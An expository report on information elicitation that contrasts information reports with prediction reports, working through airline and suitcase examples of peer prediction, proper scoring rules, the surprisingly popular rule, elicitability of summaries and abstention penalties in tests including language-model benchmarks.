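# Information Reports and Prediction Reports: Asking an Agent What It Observed or What It Believes

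## The setting and the two kinds of report

Information elicitation is the study of how to get truthful reports from people, or from other agents, about things that only they know. Suppose a traveler's plane left hours late and her suitcase did not arrive. A travel website that wants to learn about the airline can ask her either of two questions. If it asks "Was your flight bad?", her answer is an *information report*, a statement of what she observed. If it asks "What share of the airline's other passengers had a bad flight?", her answer is a *prediction report*, a statement of what she believes others observed. She knows only her own flight, but it has changed what she expects of other passengers' flights, so her experience affects both answers.

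She doesn't have to answer honestly, or at all. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) point out in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* that writing a review takes time and mostly benefits strangers. A rater may also fear retaliation or want to be nice. On review sites that pay nothing, according to Faltings in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, reviewers are mainly people with a reputation to promote or anger to vent, and the ratings cluster at the two ends of the scale.

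A payment can help only if it depends on the quality of the report, and the website would normally need the truth to judge that quality. Sometimes the truth becomes known later, as when stock prices show whether an evaluation of the stock was any good. Miller and colleagues list cases in which the website can't rely on this. There may be no objective fact about a product's "quality". Only the product's owners may know the fact, such as how often it breaks down. The fact may depend on the report, as when a member of an admissions committee rates a candidate low and then vetoes the candidate, so that the rating comes true. Or the fact may come out too late to motivate anyone now. In such cases the center can still compare one person's report with another's. Travelers on the same airline have correlated experiences, so the comparison gives some information about who is telling the truth.

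### Who observes, who asks and who pays

*Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information* (Radanovic, 2016), a doctoral thesis, gives a general version of the setting. The *center* is the party that wants the information and pays for it, here the website. An *agent* is anyone who has privately observed something and can report on it. The agent's *observation* (many papers write "signal") is one value from a set X of possible observations. For the traveler, X = {good, bad}, but X could also be star ratings from one to five or a range of pollution readings. A *peer* is another agent whose report the center uses to score the first agent's report. The center sees only the reports, not the flights or the agents' observations of them.

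Before flying, the traveler holds a *prior* belief about how her own flight and her peers' flights will go. She then flies and uses what she observes to update the prior to a *posterior belief* about her peers. She reports to the center, which pays her an amount based on her report and her peers' reports. Radanovic assumes that each agent wants the highest expected payment and is indifferent to risk. The agents' beliefs also give every possible observation a positive probability.

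An information report is an element of X, and it is honest if it equals the agent's observation. A prediction report is a probability distribution over X, and it is honest if it equals the agent's posterior belief about a peer's observation. When X has two values, a single number is enough. A traveler who answers "40%" has reported a probability of 0.4 for a bad flight and 0.6 for a good one. With five possible star ratings, she would have to report four numbers. The agent's whole report is an element of X when the center asks only for the observation, and a pair from X × P when it asks for both, where P is the set of all distributions over X.

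The website asked about a share and the definition uses a probability, but the probability equals the expected share. If the traveler thinks a passenger picked at random had a bad flight with probability 0.4, she also expects 40% of passengers to have had one. Papers differ on whether the agent has to predict what peers observed or what they reported, which are the same when peers are honest.

She could also make a prediction about the world, such as the probability that the airline is a bad one. In the literature on information that nobody can check, though, a prediction report is nearly always about peers, because the center will see the peers' reports but may never learn the truth about the airline.

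In the introduction to the thesis, Radanovic writes that the center elicits the targeted information through an information report and the agent's posterior belief through a prediction report. The pairing goes back to the Bayesian truth serum, a method for scoring survey answers that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Prelec asked respondents for their own answers and for estimates, in percentages, of how other people would answer. Witkowski and Parkes (2014) call these the "information report" and the "prediction report" in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*. Radanovic and Faltings (2013) use the same names in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, where observations can have more than two values.

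### The airline example

To calculate the traveler's beliefs, we need a model of how bad flights occur. Witkowski and Parkes use a standard model in which the world is in some hidden state and each agent's observation depends probabilistically on that state. Suppose an airline is ordinary with probability 0.8 and poor with probability 0.2. An ordinary airline has 10% of its flights go badly, and a poor one has 60%. Every traveler knows these figures but not which type of airline she is flying with. Given the airline's type, one passenger's bad flight doesn't change the probability that another passenger has one.

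Before she flies, the chance of a bad flight is

Pr(bad) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20.

Now her flight goes badly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the airline is poor is the probability of "poor airline and bad flight" divided by the probability of a bad flight:

Pr(poor | bad) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

A peer flew with the same airline, so the chance that the peer's flight was bad as well is

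Pr(peer bad | bad) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40.

Had her flight gone well, the same steps would have given

Pr(poor | good) = (0.2 × 0.4) / 0.80 = 0.1,

Pr(peer bad | good) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15.

| What the traveler knows | Chance that the airline is poor | Chance that a peer's flight was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Her flight was bad | 0.60 | 0.40 |
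| Her flight was good | 0.10 | 0.15 |

An honest traveler who had a bad flight therefore gives "bad" as her information report and 40% as her prediction report. After a good flight, she gives "good" and 15%. Her two possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each kind of flight, must average to the prior, and they do: 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.20.

The bad flight has doubled the traveler's estimate of the probability that a given peer had a bad flight, to 0.4, but she still thinks a good flight is more likely, at 0.6. Faltings describes a similar passenger, whose plane was eight hours late on an airline with an excellent reputation. If the website paid such a passenger only for agreeing with a peer, she would expect to earn more by falsely reporting "good".

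### Two conditions on what agents believe

The website can learn from comparing reports only because a bad flight changes the traveler's expectations about others. Miller and colleagues call this *stochastic relevance*, a term from a 2002 paper by Johnson, Miller, Pratt and Zeckhauser. One agent's observation is stochastically relevant for another's if the distribution of the other's observation, conditional on the first agent's, is different for each value the first agent might observe. The condition holds in the airline example, since 0.40 differs from 0.15.

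This condition fails if the traveler is asked whether she sat on the left or the right of the cabin. Her side is private information, but she can't infer anything from it about where a randomly chosen peer sat. Her expected payment for answering "left" would therefore be the same wherever she had sat, and so would her expected payment for "right". No payment computed from peers' reports could then make the true answer the best one for people on both sides. This problem rarely arises in product reviewing. Miller and colleagues prove that, when different types of product produce different patterns of experience, two distinct observations lead to identical beliefs about a peer only by a numerical coincidence, which even a tiny change in the prior would remove.

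The other condition, Radanovic's *common belief condition*, holds when all agents have the same belief system, so that any two agents who make the same observation hold the same beliefs about their peers. Radanovic and Faltings assume this when they give their agents a shared prior and a shared way of updating it. The center need not know these common beliefs. For example, the operator of a website may be sure that all travelers reason from the same figures about airlines without having the figures.

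This is a strong assumption. A frequent flyer who trusts the airline might put the chance that it is poor at 0.05 instead of 0.2. Her prior chance of a bad flight is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.125. After a bad flight, she puts the chance that the airline is poor at 0.03 / 0.125 = 0.24, and the chance that a peer has a bad flight at 0.24 × 0.6 + 0.76 × 0.1 = 0.22. She observed the same thing as the first traveler and calculated correctly, but her honest prediction is 22% and the first traveler's is 40%.

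Radanovic concedes that the condition is arguably the most stringent one and uses it mainly as a baseline for impossibility proofs, because a payment scheme that fails even when all agents think alike will not do better when they may differ. Agents decide what to report based on their beliefs about their peers, true or false, so their incentives do not depend on whether they really are alike.

### Proper scoring rules

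A prediction report is a forecast, and the theory of how to reward forecasts is much older than the truth serum. A *scoring rule* is a function S(p, o) that takes the reported distribution p and the actual outcome o and returns a score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting the distribution she believes the outcome follows, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. The idea comes from meteorology. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950, and McCarthy first stated the property clearly in 1956. Much of the recent literature treats the score as a penalty to be minimized, but in this report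 a higher score is always better.

A rule that seems to reward accuracy can easily fail the test. Suppose the center pays the traveler the probability she reported for the outcome that occurred. She believes that a peer's flight was bad with probability 0.4. If she reports r, her expected payment is 0.4r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.6 − 0.2r, which is highest at r = 0, so she does best by reporting that a bad flight is impossible.

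The *logarithmic rule*, S(p, o) = ln p(o), removes the temptation. Let q be the forecaster's true belief and p her report. Her expected score is Σ q(x) ln p(x), the sum running over all values x in X. What she loses by reporting p instead of q is

Σ q(x) ln q(x) − Σ q(x) ln p(x) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)].

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative. Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1, we have Σ q(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) − Σ q(x) = 0, and inverting the fraction changes the sign. The divergence is zero only when p and q are equal, so any misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score, and the rule is strictly proper. If the traveler with the bad flight reports her true belief of 40%, her expected score is 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6, or about −0.673.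 If she repeats the prior of 20%, it is about −0.778.

The *quadratic rule* pays 2p(o) − Σ p(x)², twice the probability given to the actual outcome minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. The subtracted sum, which the naive rule above lacked, penalizes overconfidence. The expected loss from reporting p instead of q is Σ (q(x) − p(x))², the squared distance between belief and report. If the traveler honestly reports 40%, she receives 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28 if the peer's flight was bad and 1.2 − 0.52 = 0.68 if it was good, so she expects 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.52. If she reported 20%, she would expect only 0.44.

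Authors write these rules at different scales. Radanovic halves the quadratic rule, and Brier's original is a squared error to be minimized. These differences don't affect incentives, because multiplying a score by a positive constant or adding a constant does not change the best report. The choice between the two rules can matter, though. The logarithmic score has no lower bound, so a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Radanovic thinks this is almost never a problem in practice, since the center can usually estimate how low the reported probabilities will go. Witkowski and Parkes count it against the original truth serum, whose scores contain logarithms, and build their own mechanism on the quadratic rule. The two rules can also disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters did better, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that even unlimited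 data will not settle such disagreements.

### Strictly proper mechanisms

A scoring rule needs an outcome, and the website has none. It has to work with what peers report, so the traveler's best answer depends on what she expects her peers to do. The usual minimum requirement on a payment mechanism is therefore conditional. Write τ for the payment, as a function of the agent's report and the peers' reports. Radanovic calls the mechanism *strictly proper* if, for every agent and every observation x,

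E[τ(honest report, honest peers) | x] > E[τ(any other report, honest peers) | x].

The inequality must hold for all beliefs that the assumed conditions allow, such as all those satisfying the common belief condition. Honesty is then a strict equilibrium, and many papers call this requirement Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility. It is a weaker guarantee than a scoring rule gives when the truth becomes known, because the scoring rule makes honesty the best policy whatever anyone else does. A strictly proper mechanism makes honesty the unique best reply when everyone else is honest, but it may also have equilibria in which nobody is honest.

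If the strict inequality is relaxed to "at least as great", the mechanism is only proper, which is a weak guarantee. Miller and colleagues observe that with no payments at all, truth-telling is already an equilibrium because the raters lose nothing by it, but so is every other way of reporting. Radanovic shows that when the inequality is strict, the center can multiply all payments by a large enough constant to make even a small margin outweigh the effort or loss of privacy that honest reporting requires.

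The constant may have to be large. Suppose the website scores the traveler's prediction against an honest peer's report with the quadratic rule. Suppose also that working out how her own flight bears on other people's takes effort she values at 40 cents, and that she could avoid it by repeating the prior of 20%. After a bad flight, she earns 0.08 points more by answering honestly than by repeating the prior, so any rate above five dollars a point is enough. After a good flight, her honest answer is 15% and she earns only 0.005 points more, so the website would have to pay more than eighty dollars a point.

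## What each report reveals, and when one can be derived from the other

After her bad flight, the traveler could honestly report what she observed (a bad flight), what she expects of a peer (a bad flight, with probability 0.4) or what she thinks of the airline (that it is poor, with probability 0.6). These answers are easy to confuse because they all come from the same flight, but if the website let her name only the most likely value for each, they would not all be negative. She would answer that her own flight was bad, that a peer's flight was probably good and that the airline is probably poor.

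Her belief about the airline connects the other two answers, since she derives it from her observation and then derives her prediction from it.

### Converting one report into the other

If the website knows the traveler's beliefs, it can do these calculations for her. From a report of "bad", it can calculate that she expects 40% of her peers to have had bad flights. From a report of 40%, it can infer that her own flight was bad, because only a bad flight would lead her to that prediction. The second inference requires stochastic relevance. A prediction about where her peers sat, for example, would not reveal her own side of the cabin, because she would make the same prediction from either side.

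Under these conditions, a prediction report contains no more information than an information report, even though it looks more detailed. With five possible star ratings, a prediction takes four numbers, but given the website's information, only five such sets of numbers are possible, one for each rating.

Now suppose the website doesn't know what its travelers believe and receives a prediction of 22%. The prediction could have come from the frequent flyer, who trusted the airline and then had a bad flight. It could also have come from a pessimist who thought before boarding that the airline was poor with probability 0.415. After a good flight, the pessimist lowers that probability to 0.24 and also predicts 22%. The website can't tell which traveler made the prediction, so it can't tell whether the flight was good or bad. It also can't derive a prediction from a report of "bad", because a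 traveler who predicts 40% and one who predicts 22% could both honestly give that report.

The website could tell the two apart if it also knew their predictions from before the flight, because the frequent flyer's rose from 12.5% and the pessimist's fell from about 31%. Some payment schemes for predictions rely on such changes.

### Equal forecasts from unequal evidence

Even a center that knows the agents' prior can lose information by asking only for predictions, if some agents have seen more than others. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss the same coin in private, and both start with a uniform prior over its bias. Someone with this prior who has seen h heads in t tosses predicts heads on the next toss with probability (h + 1)/(t + 2). Ann tosses once and gets a head, so her forecast is 2/3. Ben tosses four times and gets three heads, so his forecast is 4/6, which is also 2/3.

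The average of their forecasts is 0.667, but anyone who had seen all five of their tosses, four of them heads, would forecast 5/7, or about 0.714. The prior pulls each agent's forecast toward one half, and averaging doesn't weaken that pull, although the combined evidence should. If both had tossed once and seen a head, the right combined forecast would be 3/4. If both had seen three heads in four tosses, it would be 7/10. The center gets the same two forecasts in all three cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right every time.

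Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation for Aggregation*, study how a center can recover the missing information when it can score forecasts against a further draw from the same source. They show that if the center sees only one draw, no payment can elicit more from an agent than a forecast of that draw. Ann and Ben give heads the same probability, so any given report has the same expected payment for both, and a report that is best for Ann is also best for Ben.

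For some kinds of data, a forecast shows how much evidence it is based on. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of eBird, which collects bird sightings from volunteers. Suppose two volunteers both expect to see two birds in the next minute. In the standard model for such counts, the variance of a volunteer's forecast is 2 + 2/n, where n is the number of minutes watched plus a constant for the prior. The variance is 4 if n = 1 and 2.2 if n = 10, so the spread of the forecast shows how long the volunteer has been watching. A coin toss has only two outcomes, so the probability of heads fixes the whole distribution, and the spread gives no further information about the evidence.

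For coins and other categorical data, they have the center obtain two draws of its own and ask one more question: how likely are the two draws to match? If Ann knew for certain that the coin landed heads two times in three, she would put the chance of a match at (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. But she is unsure of the bias, and an unknown bias makes a match more likely, because whatever it is, it affects both tosses. Let s be the sum of the squared forecast probabilities, here 5/9, and let n be the number of tosses seen plus two for the uniform prior, which has the same weight as one head and one tail. The probability of a match is then

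b = s + (1 − s)/(n + 1), so that n = (1 − b)/(b − s).

For Ann, n = 3 and b = 2/3. For Ben, n = 6 and b = 13/21, or about 0.619. From these answers the center works out that Ann tossed once and Ben four times. It then multiplies each forecast by n and subtracts the prior, which gives one head from Ann, and three heads and one tail from Ben. It can now compute 5/7, the same value it would get from seeing every toss. This works only if the center knows the prior and Ann and Ben saw different tosses.

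The method also needs precise answers when there is a lot of evidence. Someone who forecasts 2/3 and puts the chance of a match at 57% appears to have an n of about 30. If she had said 56%, n would be 99. People who round to whole percentages therefore can't show whether they have seen dozens of tosses or a hundred.

### What the two reports reveal together

The center often cares less about the reports than about the world, such as whether the airline is poor. Suppose the website collects both reports from a large number of passengers on one airline but knows none of the figures in the model. Passengers who report a bad flight predict 40%, and the others predict 15%. If the airline is poor, 60% report a bad flight, and the average prediction is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%. If the airline is ordinary, 10% report a bad flight, and the average prediction is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 15% = 17.5%. Bad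 flights are therefore more common than predicted if the airline is poor and less common if it is ordinary.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, turned this pattern into a rule for choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predict. Their respondents vote for an answer, while *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes the rule for reported observations, as in the airline example.

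The rule works because every passenger's prediction is a weighted average of 60% and 10%, the shares of bad flights on poor and ordinary airlines. The average prediction therefore lies between these two numbers. The actual share is one of the two, so it is above the average prediction if the airline is poor and below it if the airline is ordinary. The website can apply the rule without knowing either number. It also doesn't require a majority to report bad flights. If only 40% of a poor airline's flights went badly, most of its passengers would report good flights, but the average prediction would be about 19%. The 40% who reported bad flights would exceed that, so the rule would still identify the airline as poor.

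Prelec and colleagues show that the center cannot always replace predictions about peers with beliefs about the world, even if everyone is a perfect Bayesian. They compare asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) with asking whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In their model, 2/3 of people vote yes on Philadelphia, but 20/21 would do so if it were the capital. On Columbia, 2/3 also vote yes, but only 1/6 would do so if it were not the capital. With suitable priors, both questions produce exactly the same votes, held with the same confidence.

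| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Any method that uses only votes and confidence must treat the two questions alike, so it gets one of them wrong, whereas the predictions distinguish the two questions. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that for any answer, and any set of votes and posterior beliefs about the answer, there is a model in which that answer is correct and people would have those votes and beliefs.

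### How the rule did in experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule in seven studies with 490 items in all. In three of them, groups of 51, 32 and 33 people at MIT and Princeton judged 50 statements of the form "X is the capital of Y", where Y was a state and X was its most populous city. In another, 39 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged 80 trivia statements. Twenty-five dermatologists classified skin lesions in a set of 80 images as benign or malignant, and biopsies had established the correct answers. Twenty MIT students and a group of art professionals estimated the prices of 90 artworks. In every study, the respondents also predicted how others would answer.

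Across all items, the surprisingly popular answer made 21.3% fewer errors than the majority answer. On the items where respondents also reported their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than the majority answer and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

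The gains varied widely by subject. On state capitals, the rule cut errors by 48%. People who thought a statement was true predicted on average that 73% would call it true, while those who thought it was false predicted 49%. On trivia, the rule cut errors by only 14%. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia items, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. If everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer, so the rule could improve little on a majority vote.

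The choice of questions probably helped the rule. Questions that name each state's largest city invite the mistake that people make about Philadelphia, and the researchers chose the trivia so that the majority in pilot tests was wrong on about half the items. The rule would have fewer errors to correct on questions that majorities usually get right. The samples were also small. In the researchers' simulations with 50 questions and 30 ideal respondents, the rule's advantage over majority voting was statistically significant in only about 40% of runs.

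### When the rule fails

The rule selects the best answer given the respondents' evidence, so the answer may be wrong if that evidence is misleading. It also assumes that one respondent's evidence is independent of another's, given the true state of the world. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, need only a weaker form of independence for their own method, but they warn that even this is doubtful in politics, where many people may rely on the same few noisy news sources. A respondent who wants a particular answer to win can also dishonestly predict that few people will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest using Bayesian truth serum payments to guard against this.

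Mistakes in people's predictions don't always matter. Some respondents might predict the vote in whichever world they think more likely, without allowing for the other one. Those who have the right world in mind then predict the correct answer's share accurately and the others underestimate it, so the rule still works.

Questions with more than two possible answers are harder, because several answers may turn out more popular than predicted. For these, Prelec and colleagues adjust each answer's share of the vote using what each answer's voters predict about the votes for the other answers. Their proof requires that people who vote for an answer think it more probable than anyone else does, which isn't always true. In one of their examples, the respondents most confident in the correct answer give it a probability of 0.45, but they vote for a wrong answer, to which they give 0.55. If the possible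 answers aren't known in advance, respondents can't predict the whole distribution of votes. In the 2018 doctoral thesis *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, McCoy asks them to predict the most common answers instead.

For the general case, Prelec and colleagues sketch a solution that uses the answers to all three questions put to the traveler. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be A, which favors heads two to one, B, which favors tails two to one, or C, which is fair. Many people each toss it once, and half of them report heads. The center can tell that the coin is fair, but not which letter stands for the fair coin. People who saw heads give A, B and C probabilities of 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9, and people who saw tails give 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9. To find each coin's ratio of heads to tails, the center divides the coin's probability after heads by its probability after tails, then multiplies by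 a correction computed from the two groups' predictions of each other's tosses. The correction is 1 here because the example is symmetric. The ratios are 2 for A, 1/2 for B and 1 for C, so the coin must be C.

Chen and colleagues doubt that respondents can predict one another's observations in this way unless they fully understand what the observations mean. Their method leaves observations out. Everyone reports a belief about the world, and some people also predict the average of these beliefs. In the airline example, a traveler after a bad flight believes "poor" with probability 0.6 and expects an average belief of 0.30, while a traveler after a good flight reports 0.1 and 0.175. Let u be the average belief if the airline is poor and v the average if it is ordinary. The center then has two equations,

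0.6u + 0.4v = 0.30 and 0.1u + 0.9v = 0.175,

and finds that u = 0.40 and v = 0.15. It compares these with the average belief that travelers actually report. If that is close to 0.40, the airline is poor. With more possible states, the center needs predictions from more people, at least one for each state, and their beliefs must differ enough for the equations to have a single solution.

To compare the methods, Chen and colleagues asked 199 participants from the National University of Singapore about the prices of NFTs, a type of digital collectible. Each participant saw ten of 20 NFTs, stated a belief about each one's price by dividing 100% among four ranges, and then predicted the average division. To apply the surprisingly popular rule, the researchers merged the four ranges into "low" and "high". The rule was right for 10 of the 20 items, no better than chance. For 16 items, the gap between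 average belief and average prediction was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers' own method was right for 12 items, but with only 20 items this difference from the rule's result was not significant either. The experiment gives little reason to prefer one method to the other, but it shows that the surprisingly popular rule can fail when people's beliefs and predictions barely differ.

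### An answer that looks like an observation

"The capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia" usually reports a belief, although it looks like an information report because it names one value and contains no probabilities. Most people who give this answer have never observed which city is the capital. Prelec and colleagues therefore distinguish between a respondent's evidence and her vote. Her evidence may be only that Philadelphia is a large and historic city. She uses it to form a posterior over the possible answers and, in the simplest version of their model, votes for the most probable one without reporting the probabilities.

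In the airline example, both travelers have had a bad flight, so both would say "bad" if asked what they observed. If the website instead asks "Is this airline poor?", the original traveler answers yes because she puts the probability at 0.6, while the frequent flyer answers no because he puts it at 0.24. Further evidence can change a person's vote, but not what she observed earlier. Ten good flights on the same airline could well change the original traveler's vote, and someone who learns that the capital is Harrisburg will change her vote about Philadelphia.

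Whether a vote counts as an information report depends on what the center wants to know. If a pollster wants to know which city people think is the capital, a respondent's vote is an information report because she knows her own opinion, and a prediction report would be about other people's votes. Prelec and colleagues elicit both kinds of report. If the center wants to know which city is the capital, the same vote is a rough summary of the respondent's posterior about the world, and whether she does best to name the city she considers most probable depends on how the center pays her.

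A center that mistakes such votes for independent observations will count shared assumptions many times over, as the art study by Prelec and colleagues shows. People who price an unfamiliar artwork tend to assume that expensive pieces are rare. This is reasonable for each person, but the vote count then includes the same assumption once for every voter. For an artwork worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, while the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule made up for this because the professionals also expected few votes for a high price. In effect, it lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

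## Scoring answers and predictions when the truth becomes known

What we can infer about a voter's beliefs from a vote for Philadelphia depends on how the center pays for votes. The theory is simplest when the center eventually learns the right answer.

Suppose a regulator will announce next year whether the traveler's airline is poor. The website asks her now for the probability that it is, and later scores her report against the announcement with a strictly proper rule. After her bad flight, she does best to report her true belief of 60%, even if all her peers lie, because their reports don't affect her payment. The website doesn't need to know anyone's prior either.

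Information reports are easier still to score if the website can look up the flight in the airport's records. It pays the agent if the answer matches the records, and the true answer is certain to match. A single answer about something the agent is unsure of is harder to score.

### What a single answer reveals

The traveler's suitcase is still missing. After talking to the baggage desk, she thinks it will arrive in one day with probability 0.4, in two days with probability 0.3 and in six days with probability 0.3. The website asks her for one number, the wait in days, and will later learn the actual wait.

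If she earns a fixed reward for an exact match and nothing otherwise, her expected payment for an answer is the reward times the probability she assigns to that answer. She should therefore name the value she thinks most probable, the *mode*, which is one day.

Now suppose it pays a fixed fee minus the squared error. Let Y be the actual wait, μ the mean of her belief and r her report. Since r − Y = (r − μ) + (μ − Y), squaring and taking expectations gives

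E(r − Y)² = (r − μ)² + E(μ − Y)².

The cross term, 2(r − μ) E(μ − Y), is zero because Y equals μ on average. Her report affects only (r − μ)², so she should report the mean. That is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8 days, even though she is sure the wait will not be 2.8 days.

If the website subtracts the absolute error instead, she should report the median. Raising her answer slightly costs her money if the actual wait is no longer than her answer, and saves her the same amount if it is longer. She should keep raising it as long as the wait is more likely than not to be longer than her answer, so she should stop at two days.

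| The website pays | Best report | For the suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for an exact match | Mode | 1 day |
| A fee minus the squared error | Mean | 2.8 days |
| A fee minus the absolute error | Median | 2 days |
| The same, but each day of underestimate costs three times as much as a day of overestimate | 75% quantile | 6 days |
| A fee minus the error as a percentage of the actual wait | Median, after dividing each probability by the length of the wait | 1 day |

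A request for her "best prediction" is therefore ambiguous. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that this ambiguity can badly mislead anyone comparing forecasters. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and scored 100,000 forecasts from each of three forecasters. A statistician knew how the price was generated and always reported the true mean, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician won on squared error, but the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist won when the error was divided by the forecast.

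The percentage error in the table's last row favors low forecasts, but between 44% and 52% of respondents in three surveys of businesses from 1995 to 2007 used it. Gneiting advises either telling forecasters the scoring formula in advance or asking them for a particular summary, such as the mean, and scoring it with a formula that rewards that summary.

The center can also ask for a set of values. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) describes an interface on which workers select every option they think could be correct. Their selections reveal the *support* of their beliefs, meaning all the values to which they assign positive probability. The traveler would select one, two and six days, which would show which waits she considers possible but not how likely she thinks each one is.

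### Which summaries a payment can elicit

A summary of a belief is *elicitable* if some payment rule makes reporting it the agent's single best choice, whatever belief the agent might hold. Gneiting traces the idea to unpublished work by Osband from 1985 and the term to a 2008 paper by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham. Means are elicitable, and so are medians and other quantiles under mild conditions.

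No payment rule can elicit the variance. Suppose one did. If a traveler is certain that her suitcase will arrive in one day, her variance is zero, so her best report is 0. The same is true if she is certain that it will arrive in six days. Now suppose she gives each of these waits a probability of one half. Her best report is still 0, because it pays more than any other report whichever wait occurs. But her variance is 6.25, so the rule does not elicit it.

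The argument gives a general test for whether a summary is elicitable. If the summary has the same value under two beliefs, it must also have that value under every mixture of them.

The center can get around the problem by asking for two numbers, the mean of Y² and the mean of Y. Both are elicitable, and the variance equals the first minus the square of the second. The traveler with the original three-way belief would report 12.4 and 2.8, and the website would calculate 12.4 − 7.84 = 4.56. Frongillo and Waggoner (2024), in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, describe a similar solution in finance. Bank regulators use a risk measure called expected shortfall, roughly the average loss on the worst days. No payment can elicit it alone, but a payment can elicit it together with the quantile that marks where the worst days begin.

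A summary can pass the mixture test and still not be elicitable. The mode of a continuous quantity passes the test, but Heinrich proved in 2014 that no payment elicits it. An exact match has probability zero, so the website would have to reward near misses. If it paid for any answer within an hour of the suitcase's arrival, for example, the traveler would name the midpoint of the most likely two-hour window. A narrower window would bring her answer closer to the mode but would not guarantee that she reports the mode.

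The test also applies to multiple-choice questions, for which Lambert and Shoham (2009) worked out exactly when payments can induce truthful answers. Suppose the website asks how likely the airline is to be poor and offers the options "under 25%", "25% to 75%" and "over 75%". The following payments work:

| Answer | Payment if poor | Payment if ordinary | Expected payment at belief p |
|---|---|---|---|
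| Under 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% to 75% | 0.75 | −0.25 | p − 0.25 |
| Over 75% | 1 | −1 | 2p − 1 |

At p = 0.6, the three answers have expected payments of 0, 0.35 and 0.2, so the traveler picks the middle one. If the website merged the two outer options into "below 25% or above 75%", no payments would work. The merged option would have to be the best choice for people at 10% and at 90%, but then it would also be the best choice for someone halfway between them, at 50%.

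These payments combine simple bets. A bet at threshold t pays 1 − t if the airline is poor and costs t if it isn't, so its expected value is p − t and the traveler should accept it only if p exceeds t. Giving the middle answer amounts to accepting the bet at 0.25, and giving the top answer amounts to accepting the bets at both 0.25 and 0.75.

The website could instead offer a bet at every threshold and treat a report of r as accepting every bet with a threshold below r. Let y be 1 if the airline is poor and 0 otherwise. She then receives a total of ry − r²/2, which is the quadratic rule again, apart from its scale and a term that does not depend on her report. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) notes that proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of such threshold scores.

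### The option to abstain

A single bet of this kind is enough to elicit an answer only from agents who are confident in it. The center chooses a threshold t and pays 1 for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If the agent's best answer is right with probability p, she expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p > t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. An agent who is 85% confident expects a score of 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.4 and should answer. The traveler, who is 60% confident that the airline is poor, expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. If the website lowered t to 0.5, the penalty would be 1, her expected score would be 0.2, and she should answer.

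*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating this rule in the instructions of tests for language models. The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which is a mistake because a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. Several school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers. Without a penalty, a guess can only help, so abstaining is never the best policy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews grade answers only as right or wrong.

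The same incentive appears in the literature in other forms. For t = 0.75, they are:

| Form of the rule | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Rescaled bet | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Multiplying the first row by 0.25 gives the second, and adding 0.75 to every entry gives the third. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the rescaled bet, and Moon tested the reward for abstaining.

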